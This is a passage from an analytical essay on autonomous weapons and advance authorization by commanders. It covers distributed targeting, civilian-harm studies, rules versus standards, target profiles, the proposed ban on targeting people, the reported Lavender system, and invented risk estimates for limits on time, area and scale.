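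Sharkey and Cummings agree that hurried approval is weak but disagree about the remedy, and the evidence about bias does not settle the disagreement. If an operator decides badly in ten seconds, that is a reason to give him more time, give him better information, or take the decision away from him. It supports moving the decision earlier only if the person deciding earlier can know what the operator would have needed to know. Cummings accepts this limit. She thinks autonomous weapons already suit fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges, but in 2019 she did not trust computer vision to recognize moving or unexpected ones. The technology has improved since, but someone must still meet her condition by showing that the weapon does better than a person in the circumstances where forces will use it.

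### How much the pilot decides

Sharkey's ideal, a fully informed person who deliberates over each target, is rarer in practice than the public debate suggests. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, took part in targeting courses and war games and talked to more than 50 military practitioners. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that does not state the Red Cross's own position, she describes a routine mission. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a night of heavy cloud and rain. Before takeoff, the pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of likely civilian harm, a recommended weapon, the exact aim point and the weather forecast.

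The pilot then flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target. Cloud hides the compound, so the pilot does not confirm it by eye and relies on the people who validated it and on the aircraft's systems. The onboard computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and satellite signals guide the bomb down. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyzes the law. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across many people, and that asking whether the pilot alone has it may be the wrong question.

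In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) explains where the decisions happen. In NATO operations, political leaders approve broad sets of targets, the force commander turns their guidance into military tasks, and staff then analyze, vet, validate, nominate and rank individual targets before anyone assigns a weapon. By one estimate she cites, intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. She also quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that people absorbed in daily routine may lose sight of the purpose and slip into "blind target servicing".

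Ekelhof shows that the person who pulls the trigger need not be the one who judges. But the bombing mission she describes is a poor precedent for the invented case. Analysts studied the compound, lawyers and a commander approved it as a target, and someone estimated the harm from bombing it at the chosen aim point. Several people shared the work, but together they approved one identified target. In the invented case, nobody has prepared a target package on any of the radars the four munitions may find.

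Some of the people who developed the idea of meaningful human control also think it covers more than the decision to fire. In a commentary for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of them describes human control as all the structures that people create to manage the conduct of war. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* describes the operator as someone who arrives late and can influence a weapon only if its designers made that possible. These views are compatible with the US emphasis on early work. The difference is that their proponents expect the early work to leave later people the means to make decisions.

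### Mistakes at the trigger

CNA's study of US operations provides the strongest evidence that late decisions go wrong. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In May 2011, soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province had come under attack every day for a week. They saw what looked like four men digging on a ridge the enemy had used before, one with a weapon slung over his back. The commander approved an attack. The people on the ridge were children cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed a girl and wounded four others.

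From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan moved some critical tasks earlier. Planners looked for risks to civilians, placed snipers in advance so that troops would need bombs less often, and studied daily life in an area so that soldiers would not mistake it for a threat. The force's operations caused fewer civilian casualties, and the available data showed no apparent harm to its missions. CNA concludes that control should cover the whole targeting process and that the UN talks should focus on preventing mistaken attacks.

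This is good evidence for early judgment, though not for early judgment alone. The Afghan reforms prepared soldiers better but still left them to decide whether to fire. CNA's cases are also a record of mistakes, so they cannot show how often a soldier held fire because something looked wrong. It did happen in one case, in February 2010, when helicopter crews attacking a convoy in Uruzgan province saw people running from the vehicles in the bright clothes that Afghan women wear. The crews stopped and reported possible civilian casualties. The attack had already caused 23, but the crews ended it because they saw something that planners had not told them.

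### Rules and standards

Legal theorists have a general account of when to decide early. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when someone gives the law its content. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance how fast is too fast. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because someone has to decide in each case what speed was excessive. On the battlefield, an order not to attack within 300 meters of a hospital is a rule, and the duty of proportionality is a standard.

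Kaplow largely compares the effort involved, which a good rule requires once, when it is worked out, and a standard requires every time someone applies it. Rules therefore suit frequent, similar situations, and standards suit rare, varied ones. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), argued that any rule fits its purpose imperfectly. A restaurant that bans dogs to protect its customers' peace will turn away a silent dog and admit a shouting man. He still saw a case for following rules that fit badly, because they take decisions away from people who might decide worse.

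Both writers help to explain the evidence from war. A rule does better when the person on the spot is frightened, hurried or expecting an attack, as the soldiers in Kunar were. It also makes forces more predictable, which matters to friendly pilots flying home past their own air defenses. A standard does better when the important facts appear late, or when the enemy can learn the rule and exploit it. CNA notes that in 2003 Iraqi forces misused protected symbols such as the Red Crescent and placed equipment at protected sites. A fixed rule to spare any vehicle with a red crescent would have given them safe transport, and a fixed rule to ignore the symbol would have endangered ambulances.

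CNA draws a related warning from early self-driving cars. A 2015 study found them five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, yet never at fault. In 2017, a self-driving bus on its first day in service stopped correctly behind a taxi, which then backed into it. The crash rate of these prototypes is no guide to cars today, but they illustrate how a machine can follow every rule its designers thought of and still fail to achieve the purpose of those rules.

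When a person will be present, a commander can choose how much to fix in advance and how much to leave open. An autonomous weapon takes away part of that choice. If she orders it not to attack where civilian harm would be excessive, the order has no effect unless somebody has turned "excessive" into something the weapon can detect. This has to be done before launch, and the result may be a distance, a number of people in a camera image, or a pattern that software has learned from examples. The munitions in the invented case sense only radio signals, so a standard about civilians has no effect on them.

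### Whether anyone can write moral judgment down

Some philosophers think better sensors would not remove the difficulty. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that no list of rules can capture moral judgment. Such judgment may require imagination, moral experience, revising principles and intuitions in light of each other, or seeing certain facts as moral considerations in the first place. They hold that a machine cannot do these things even in principle. If they are right, a person who writes rules for a machine cannot fully pass on her moral judgment to it.

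Military doctrine partly supports them. NATO's targeting manual, which Ekelhof treats as the cornerstone of the alliance's practice, "requires judgment in application". And Scharre's team spared the girl without consulting any rule.

One answer is that an authorization needs to contain only enough of morality for the cases it covers. CNA points out that civilians are rare underwater and that missiles are easy to tell from civilian objects. A commander who confines a weapon to attacking incoming missiles over open sea has few moral complications to foresee, and she uses her own unwritten judgment in deciding that the setting is simple enough. The argument therefore counts against authorizations for complicated places and much less against narrow ones.

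Another reply is that machine learning software can learn from thousands of human decisions without anyone writing down the rule behind them. This weakens an argument about lists of rules, though Purves and his coauthors would still deny that such software perceives anything as a moral consideration. It also creates a new problem for advance authorization. An officer can read a written rule and object to it, but she can know a learned pattern only through its results on test cases. She may be approving a pattern that resembles good judgment without being able to say what she has approved.

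Defenders can also argue that weapons following imperfect rules may still kill fewer civilians than imperfect soldiers do. CNA suggests that if autonomous weapons proved safer, the legal duty to take feasible precautions might require states to use them. But Purves and his coauthors argue that even if a machine made decisions as good as a person's or better, it would not make them for the right reasons, so its acts would be morally deficient in at least one respect.

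That point is strongest against a machine considered on its own. With advance authorization, the commander who launches the munition acts for reasons. If her reasons cover the strike, the munition carries out her decision much as a shell would. Otherwise there is no good reason behind the strike, and the critics are right again, on the same grounds as before.

### When each person relies on the next

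Spreading judgment over many people risks mutual deferral, in which each person leaves a question to someone else and nobody answers it. Suppose testers find that the invented munition sometimes mistakes a civilian weather radar for a military one, but accept this because an operator can call off a bad attack. The staff officer who writes the procedures sees that the munition has passed its tests and tells operators to intervene only on clear evidence of an error. The commander relies on the test certificate and the procedures. The operator sees that a signal matches the target profile and assumes the testers dealt with civilian signals. Everyone has behaved reasonably, but nobody has asked whether there is a weather radar in these 400 square kilometers.

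Adding a second checker can even make things worse. If a tester and an operator are both careful and each catches 90 percent of the errors that reach them, only one error in 100 gets past both. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only half, 25 get through, compared with ten for a single careful checker. These numbers are invented, and real checkers may not relax so much, but the example shows why the number of people who reviewed a weapon is poor evidence of how well anyone judged it.

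Something like this happened on April 2, 2003, when an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. An early-warning aircraft had identified the jet and its companion as friendly, but the battery's own system tracked them as unknown and did not connect the two sets of information. It then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile. The operator ordered the launchers into operating mode without examining the track, and within seconds the system fired by itself, though no person had decided to attack the jet. CNA also lists earlier failures: planners had set no safe corridors for returning aircraft, training had not emphasized comparing the battery's data with other sources, and the crew did not consult a higher headquarters that might have known more.

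Sharkey cites Patriot's friendly-fire losses in Iraq as an example of people having too little time to veto. CNA puts at least as much weight on poor preparation. The two explanations are compatible. The operator had only seconds to correct a problem that planners could have prevented in the months before, but he had also not been watching information that was available before the crisis.

People defer to each other even without automation. Cummings describes how fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. One person aboard a control aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the no-fly zone, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the pilots, did not know. The pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

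In Uruzgan, a drone had watched the convoy for about three and a half hours, so time was not the main problem. Image analysts reported that children were present, but their reports went through the drone's crew, and the ground force deciding whether to attack never learned of them.

A check also adds little when it relies on the same information as the decision it is meant to test. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with the same kind of satellite-guided bomb that Ekelhof's pilot dropped. The bombing killed three journalists. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away, but they worked partly from faulty maps, and reviewers did not catch the mistake. A pilot above the clouds, trusting the target package, could hardly have caught it either.

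Confidence in technology can encourage people to leave more to it. CNA cites a study of one period and one kind of operation in Afghanistan, which found that drone strikes caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. The drones had good cameras and precise weapons, and CNA thinks this reputation lulled forces into using inadequate targeting procedures. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defense systems, found that militaries had more gradually come to treat a reduced role for operators as acceptable and "appropriate", although policymakers had never openly stated such a norm.

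### Which parts of the objection survive

The objection survives wherever a fact could change the decision and nobody has dealt with it. The commander can deal with such a fact in one of four ways:

- She can establish that it will not vary, for instance that no civilian transmitter uses the signal in the target profile.
- She can limit the operation so that it does not arise, for instance by searching only where nobody lives.
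- She can use a weapon that detects the fact and stops.
- She can leave the decision to a named person who will have the information, the time and the means to act.

Mutual deferral is usually hidden in the last of these, when an order leaves a question to "the operator", who has no way to answer it.

In the invented case, the commander may have dealt with the radar's signal if the tests were good. She could deal with a ceasefire by keeping a radio link and a person to use it, or by shortening the mission. She has not dealt with the apartment building, because the munitions cannot detect it, the area is too large to be empty, and nobody will be watching.

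She might answer that she judged that perhaps one radar in 30 would be near homes, and that silencing the enemy's air defenses was worth that risk. This is a real judgment, and the legal test does concern *expected* harm. But she made it about the operation as a whole, knowing that it might include a strike she would have refused if shown it. Such an estimate can justify a launch when it is low and she has good grounds for it, but it does not mean that anybody judged the strike on the radar beside the apartment building.

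## Describing the target in advance: objects and people

How much a commander can judge in advance depends first on what she allows the weapon to attack. In the invented case she chose a kind of radar, and the danger came from what might be next to it. If she sent similar munitions after enemy soldiers, she would also have to consider that a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded is no longer a lawful target.

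### How a target profile works

An air-defense radar sends out pulses at a characteristic frequency, length and spacing. Intelligence staff record these values, and engineers load them into a munition with a tolerance around each one. In flight, the munition's receiver measures incoming signals, and software compares them with the stored values. If they fall within the tolerance, the munition dives toward the source. For other targets, engineers use other measurements, such as a submarine's sonar signature and direction of travel, or a tank's shape and engine heat.

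Whoever sets the tolerance is judging which mistakes to accept. A narrow tolerance will make the munition ignore a real radar whose crew has changed its settings, while a wide one will let more civilian transmitters fit the profile. If a commander orders attacks on "air-defense radars" without specifying the tolerance, the engineers make that choice. Her authorization still covers everything that fits the profile, so she needs to know what fits.

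Under international humanitarian law, an object must meet two conditions to be a military objective. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Military radars, tanks, fighter jets and warships generally meet the first condition by nature, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A warship adds to the enemy's strength whatever it is doing, and its signature differs from a merchant ship's. The paper reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against targets of this kind, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene.

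Even for these targets, matching the profile doesn't settle whether they meet the second part of the definition. A tank may still match its profile after its crew has abandoned it or the commander's side has captured it, though destroying it would gain her nothing. The profile also doesn't show whether a clinic is beside the tank, so the commander has to protect any clinic by other means, such as limits on where and when the weapon searches.

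The ICRC wants a commander to assess the legality of every strike the weapon could make. It argues that each strike is a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can make a legal assessment after that. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. The disagreement matters if she estimates that one radar in 30 stands near homes. If the whole mission is a single attack, she can weigh the total expected harm against the advantage of disabling the enemy's air defenses. If each strike is an attack, she also has to be satisfied that any strike near homes would be lawful on its own.

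### Trucks, bridges and power stations

Many objects become military objectives only for a time. A civilian truck that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target while it does so. The next week it may carry a family away from the fighting, with its shape and engine heat unchanged. A bridge may become a target because enemy forces are about to cross it, and that depends on what their commanders intend.

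A power station is even harder to describe in advance, because the facts that determine whether it may be attacked don't change how it looks from above. It may supply a military headquarters and a hospital from the same turbines, and a strike might offer no military advantage if the headquarters has its own generators. Even if the station is a military objective, the commander must weigh what will happen to the patients when the hospital loses power.

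Fixed objects of this kind are therefore easy to recognize but hard to classify in advance as legitimate targets. This qualifies Missy Cummings's view that autonomous weapons already suit bridges, because a senior person's certification that a bridge is a legitimate target can go out of date even though the bridge has not moved.

The ICRC recommends a treaty rule restricting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It quotes a study group of international lawyers who warned that classifying objects in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". Additional Protocol I presumes that an object normally used by civilians is civilian when its status is in doubt.

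The proposed rule would exclude some cases that a careful commander could judge. Suppose her forces have watched a supply road for a week, the enemy has closed it to civilians, and only army trucks now use it. She may have good grounds to treat any truck on that road as military for the next hour. Those grounds come from watching the road and would not appear in any profile of a truck. An authorization for such targets should list the observations it is based on, so that whoever uses it can tell when they no longer hold.

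### Why people are harder to describe

Combatants are generally lawful targets, but not once they are *hors de combat*, meaning they have surrendered or are defenseless because of wounds or sickness. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether someone is taking part can depend on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a base. He is still protected if he means to sell them for his own profit, but if he is helping the enemy, forces may attack him while he does it.

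A sensor can record a person's movements but not the reasons for them. Surrender is also hard to recognize, because no single gesture has an agreed meaning. Canada and the United States treat a white flag as a request to talk, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. A soldier bending to put down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it, and a wounded man may lie still, crawl toward the enemy for help or wave incoherently in pain. Any of these people can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds.

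Members of an army or an organized armed group are lawful targets because of their membership, even when they are asleep, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say all law-abiding countries follow this policy. On that view, membership can be almost as stable as a warship's status. If a commander knows that only enemy soldiers occupy a remote trench, she can judge in advance that anyone in it is a combatant. Artillery crews rely on such judgments, even though a shell can't recognize surrender either.

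The comparison with artillery is weaker when a weapon attacks people individually. The protocol protects anyone whom an attacker recognizes, or should recognize, as out of the fight. Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, asked how injured soldiers would be spared with nobody there to recognize their condition. A gunner several miles away cannot see a man raising his hands, whereas a loitering munition may have him on camera as it dives, with nobody watching. The ICRC warns that swarms of such weapons could strike so many wounded and surrendering soldiers that the attack would breach the ban on fighting with no intention of leaving survivors.

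Better software could narrow the gap by blocking attacks on anyone who is lying down or has their hands up. But the enemy would soon learn the rule, and healthy soldiers would lie down. Engineers would then have to choose between a weapon that is easy to fool and one that kills some of the wounded.

### The proposed ban on targeting people

The ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that apply force directly to people rather than objects. Its legal reason is that a target profile fixed before launch is unlikely to account for all the signs that a person is protected. It also has ethical reasons. Its *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) summarizes the argument that human dignity depends partly on how someone is killed, including the process by which others decide to kill them, and concludes that the type of target is perhaps the most important factor in judging an autonomous weapon.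 In 2023 the United Nations and the Red Cross jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that machines should not cross, as Global Issues reported in *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

*Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), from Stop Killer Robots, also calls for a ban. It stresses the Red Cross's point that the victim, not the user, triggers the strike. But a truck can trigger a strike too, and its driver may die. The munitions in the invented case would probably kill the radar's crew. Someone who accepts the argument from dignity has to explain why those deaths are different. One answer is that the commander has decided to destroy a radar, for reasons she can give, while a weapon that targets people has to sort human beings by their measurements. The ICRC paper accepts that the same concerns might justify limits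 on some weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to people.

The ICRC cites two precedents for a ban. States banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. They banned anti-personnel mines, which are also set off by a person, only after long experience of the harm. The laser ban is the more encouraging precedent, but time may be short. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, referred to growing reports that forces are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The mine ban is a more awkward precedent because the United States never joined it.

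States that resist new treaty rules have mostly argued about autonomous weapons in general. Arms Control Today printed the ICRC summary beside a US statement from April 2018, which gave the reasons for opposing any new political or legal document:

- Existing law is a robust framework for all weapons, and governments can apply it through weapon reviews.
- Advances in autonomy and machine learning could help forces distinguish civilians from combatants and reduce harm to both civilians and friendly troops.
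- Governments did not yet understand the technology well enough to judge its effects.

The second reason bears most directly on weapons that target people. If such a weapon made fewer mistakes than the soldiers in Kunar who mistook children with sickles for fighters, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. To show that a weapon makes fewer mistakes, a state would need results from realistic trials in which people surrender, fall wounded and carry tools that resemble rifles. The third reason has weakened with eight more years of experience, and uncertainty about a weapon is also a reason not to use it on people. The ICRC agrees that existing law already applies, and wants a treaty partly because states interpret that law differently.

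In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, according to Anews. These states want rules of some kind, but not necessarily a ban on targeting people. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules at the November review conference, which works by consensus. For now, the 2023 US directive contains no ban on targeting people, only the senior review.

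### Lavender and rules about people

The most detailed public account of rules fixed in advance for targeting people concerns Israel's reported practice in Gaza. Lavender is software that helps intelligence officers identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It is not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes. *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call based on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reports that this approval had become almost a formality for junior fighters. The Israeli military denies this.

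| Rule | What the officers told +972 Magazine | What the IDF says |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes on the list | Software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and those above a movable cut-off became potential targets | The system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and does not predict who is a terrorist |
| Check before a strike | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must verify independently that each target is lawful |
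| Accepted error | About 10 percent | No figure given |
| Civilian deaths allowed | 15 or 20 for a junior fighter, and several times more than 100 for a senior commander | Commanders assess each strike individually and refuse those with excessive expected harm |

In a private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of an Israeli military data science center described a scoring system used in 2021. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he said the software found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, but insisted that people made the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses such a system. Country News reported that the military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules of engagement changed after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, but maintained that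 its methods were lawful.

Reporting by The New York Times gives some independent support for the figure of 20. According to the Reuters account in Dawn, the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and found that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. It also found that the military had removed a daily limit on how many civilians it could endanger in total.

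The 2026 documentary *NAZA* adds less corroboration than one might expect from its 24 military witnesses. One of its directors, Yuval Abraham, carried out the 2024 investigation, and the filmmakers had published some of the soldiers' accounts in +972 Magazine before finishing the film, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation* (2026). The military rejects the film's claims too.

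The 20-second check and the 10 percent error rate rest on the accounts of the anonymous officers, which also conflict. One said the mass bombing of junior fighters stopped after a week or two, while others dated the blanket approval of Lavender's list to about two weeks into the war. The military's statement mostly describes what its directives require, and officers under pressure may not have followed them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully assess the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

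If the officers' account is broadly right, the cut-off was the most important decision in the process. The software looked for features shared with known militants. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak identify the method as positive-unlabeled learning, in which software learns from confirmed examples of one group and a much larger mass of people whom nobody has classified. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit suggests clues such as sharing a chat group with a militant, or frequently changing phones or addresses. But people in a bombed territory change phones and addresses to survive, as Great Reporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out. Nobody outside the military knows exactly which clues Lavender uses.

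Officers lowered the cut-off on days when they ran short of targets, one of them told +972 Magazine, and at its peak the list held 37,000 people. Lowering the cut-off undermines the reported accuracy of 90 percent, which came from a manual check of several hundred names. A sample that size can estimate an error rate to within three or four percentage points, but only for the list it came from. In an invented example, a high cut-off lists 20,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. If officers then lower it and add 17,000 people who resemble known militants less closely, and 40 percent of these are mistakes, almost a quarter of the people on the full list are there wrongly. Approval of a profile should therefore lapse when someone changes its cut-off.

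The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a broader category than lawful targets. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defense workers. If the checkers defined affiliation as loosely, they would have counted a civil defense worker on the list as correctly identified.

The 20-second check could not catch such errors. Officers listened for a man's voice because they assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake, so a man who was wrongly listed would pass. A senior officer said that many mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother, and the check would miss those too.

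The same officer, who had lost people on October 7, defended the system because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is an argument for rules, which can restrain people who are angry or grieving. But by his own account, officers lowered the cut-off when their superiors shouted at them for more targets, and a rule that people can loosen under pressure offers little protection from their state of mind.

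The permitted number of civilian deaths also changed. The officers said it began at 15 for a junior fighter, fell to five after a week, and then rose again because the lower figure made it hard to attack families at home. The United States has also used fixed numbers. Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against the Islamic State, said an attack expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of US Central Command, and that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. In his account, the number determined when someone more senior had to decide, whereas the Israeli officers described strikes that could go ahead under a fixed number without anyone weighing the particular target against the people around him.

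Such a limit also works only if the estimate behind it is accurate. +972 Magazine reported that software miscounted the residents of targeted homes, and that bombs sometimes destroyed a house when the man they were meant to kill was not inside.

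## Setting limits on time, area, target type and scale

The commander in the invented case could have her munitions search a smaller area than 400 square kilometers, or search for less than six hours. She could also have engineers narrow the target profile, or launch one munition instead of four. Each limit reduces the difference between what she knew when she signed the order and what a munition finds when it arrives.

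*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, divides the practical means of human control into three kinds. People can restrict the weapon's use, including its targets, how long it runs and where it goes. They can control its surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out of the area. They can also supervise it and step in. A commander whose munitions fly out of radio contact over enemy territory has to rely almost entirely on restricting their use.

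Article 36 (2016), a British disarmament group, proposes that the user of a weapon should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. Limits on area and time make the context easier to know. Reconnaissance crews can survey 100 square kilometers more closely than 400, and what they see is more likely to still be true after one hour than after six.

A time limit restricts how outdated the commander's information can become. After launch, families can come home, trucks can park and governments can sign ceasefires. A homing missile that searches only in the last seconds of its flight leaves little time for such changes. An area limit reduces how much the commander has to know and lets her exclude a town or an airport. A limit on target type reduces the number of things the weapon could mistake for a target. A limit on scale, meaning the number of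 munitions or strikes, may not make any single mistake less likely, but it restricts how often the weapons can repeat a mistake before a person finds out.

### An estimate for the invented case

Some invented figures show how much each limit achieves. Suppose the 400 square kilometers contain two civilian radars when the munitions arrive, and on average another 0.5 switch on there every hour. Each has a 2 percent chance of being a false match, a rate that testers would have to establish in trials. The expected number of wrongful attacks is:

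(radars there at the start + new radars per hour × hours) × share of the area × chance of a false match

In six hours, three more radars switch on, so the munitions encounter five in total. With a 0.02 chance of a wrongful attack at each radar, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.10, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent.

| Limits (all figures invented) | Civilian radars encountered | Chance of a false match | Expected wrongful attacks |
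|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km², six hours | 5 | 2% | 0.10 |
| 400 km², one hour | 2.5 | 2% | 0.05 |
| 100 km², six hours | 1.25 | 2% | 0.025 |
| 400 km², six hours, tighter profile | 5 | 1% | 0.05 |
| 100 km², one hour, tighter profile | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |

Cutting the mission from six hours to one only halves the expected number of wrongful attacks, because a time limit excludes just the radars that would have switched on later. The two radars present from the start add 0.04 expected wrongful attacks however short the search is. An area limit reduces the number of both initial and later radars, so searching a quarter of the area gives a quarter of the expected wrongful attacks. A narrower target profile leaves the number of encounters unchanged but lowers the chance that each one leads to a wrongful attack.

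The number of munitions does not appear in the formula. If each false match is independent of the others, the chance of two or more wrongful attacks is only about 0.4 percent, so sending one munition instead of four would prevent few wrongful attacks. The number would matter much more if the errors had a common cause. Suppose all five civilian radars are the same model, and the 2 percent is the chance that this model fits the profile. In 98 missions out of 100 nothing goes wrong, but in the other two the munitions may attack one civilian radar after another until all four munitions are used. Sending a single munition would limit the damage to one radar.

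Limits can also prevent a mission from finding a target. If the enemy switches on no radar during a one-hour mission, the commander will be tempted to send another, and then another. If she renews the six-hour order every night for a month, she should expect about three wrongful attacks. An authorization therefore needs to limit how often forces may use it, as well as each use.

### What breaks the estimate

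The calculation assumes that the munitions come across every civilian radar once, that radars appear at a steady rate and are spread evenly over the area, and that every false match leads to an attack. Some of these assumptions greatly affect the result.

If a munition checks a radar again on every pass, the risk grows for as long as it circles. Suppose the 2 percent applies to each hour that a radar is within the munitions' reach. Over six hours, the radars there at the start and the later arrivals add up to 21 radar-hours, so the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.42 instead of 0.10. For a one-hour mission it is about 0.045, slightly less than the earlier figure. A time limit then reduces the risk far more than it does in the table, so the commander needs to know whether the testers measured errors per encounter or per hour.

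Civilian radars also tend to cluster around airports and harbors. The expected number is 0.055 instead of 0.025 if the quarter of the area she picks contains both of the original radars, and 0.015 if it contains neither. She gains more by choosing the area carefully than by just making it smaller.

The 2 percent estimate would also be out of date if enemy crews retuned their radars to resemble civilian ones, or if engineers then widened the profile to include the retuned radars.

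The estimate also leaves out people near real targets. If one enemy radar in 30 stands near homes and each of the four munitions hits an enemy radar, the expected number of strikes near homes is 0.13, which is higher than the expected number of wrongful attacks. A better target profile would not prevent these strikes, because the munitions would be hitting the targets she intended. Of the four limits, a carefully chosen area does the most to reduce them.

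### How much counts as one attack

Whether the commander may launch depends on the military advantage she expects and on how much of the mission she may weigh at once. The rule of proportionality applies to an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offense or in defense. The protocol sets no maximum length, area or number of strikes for an attack.

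Some states read the term broadly. When they ratified the protocol, Britain, Germany and several others declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage expected from the whole attack, not from isolated parts of it. Under that reading, the commander may judge the six-hour mission as a whole. The ICRC reads the term more narrowly and treats each strike as a separate attack. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons interviewed by the Future of Life Institute, holds that a commander has "a moral obligation to undertake precaution and proportionality in each attack" and cannot pass it to the weapon. Her position makes the commander responsible for judging, but does not establish how much a single judgment can cover.

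The broad reading sets no obvious limit on how much one decision can cover. Suppose the commander keeps replacing munitions and lets them search the area for 30 days. On the invented figures, they would encounter 362 civilian radars and wrongly attack about seven. She might still conclude that a month without enemy radar outweighs this harm, and that one decision, made before she had any news from the first day, would cover all of these attacks. The protocol rules out part of this by forbidding bombardments that treat separate military objectives in a town as a single objective, but it has no equivalent rule for open country.

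The narrow reading is hard to apply to some ordinary weapons. A commander who orders 200 shells fired at a trench line does not weigh the effect of each shell, and few lawyers would say she must. Defenders of the narrow reading can answer that she chose the trench line and knows what is there, while the commander with the munitions does not know where they will strike.

Tight limits make it matter less whether a commander weighs strikes separately or together. If she sends one munition over 25 square kilometers for 20 minutes, there can be only one strike, and the question is the same either way. With four munitions and six hours, the answers can differ, so the authorization should record which strikes she weighed together.

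Some writers would judge whether people control a weapon by the limits placed on it. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, calls "meaningful human control" useless and potentially harmful as a standard unless it is refined, and proposes judging a system by time, geography and discernment. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other specialists, doubt that one set of rules can suit every weapon. They think lighter control may be enough for defenses against incoming rockets and for weapons in very limited environments. But they find a Dutch proposal deeply problematic to the extent that it would leave a weapon unrestrained after deployment, especially among civilians. Under their approach, the six-hour mission might be acceptable over open sea and unacceptable over the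 villages in the invented case.

### Calling off an attack

Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive. A requisitioned truck, for instance, may return to civilian use before a weapon reaches it.

This duty is hard to apply when nobody is watching. If the munitions have no radio link, the commander can truthfully say that no change became apparent to her. Read literally, the rule would then favor armies that keep their commanders uninformed. A more sensible reading starts with the choice of weapon, because the protocol also requires attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing the means of attack. If she could have used munitions with a working link, she should have to explain why she did not.

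Where no link to the weapon is possible, a time limit partly compensates by reducing the chance of an event that would have made the commander call off the attack. If that chance is 1 percent in any hour, it is about 6 percent over a six-hour mission, compared with 1 percent over a one-hour mission.

Engineers can also design a munition to fly to an empty field and disable itself unless it receives a signal at a set interval, say every 15 minutes. A withdrawn order could then remain in force for at most 15 minutes. But an enemy can end every attack by jamming the signal, so armies that face heavy jamming have a strong reason to lengthen the interval or drop the requirement.

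### Writing down instructions for foreseen situations

A commander can also decide beforehand what should happen if circumstances change. Kate Devitt suggests putting such decisions in writing as advance control directives, as patients do in their medical directives.

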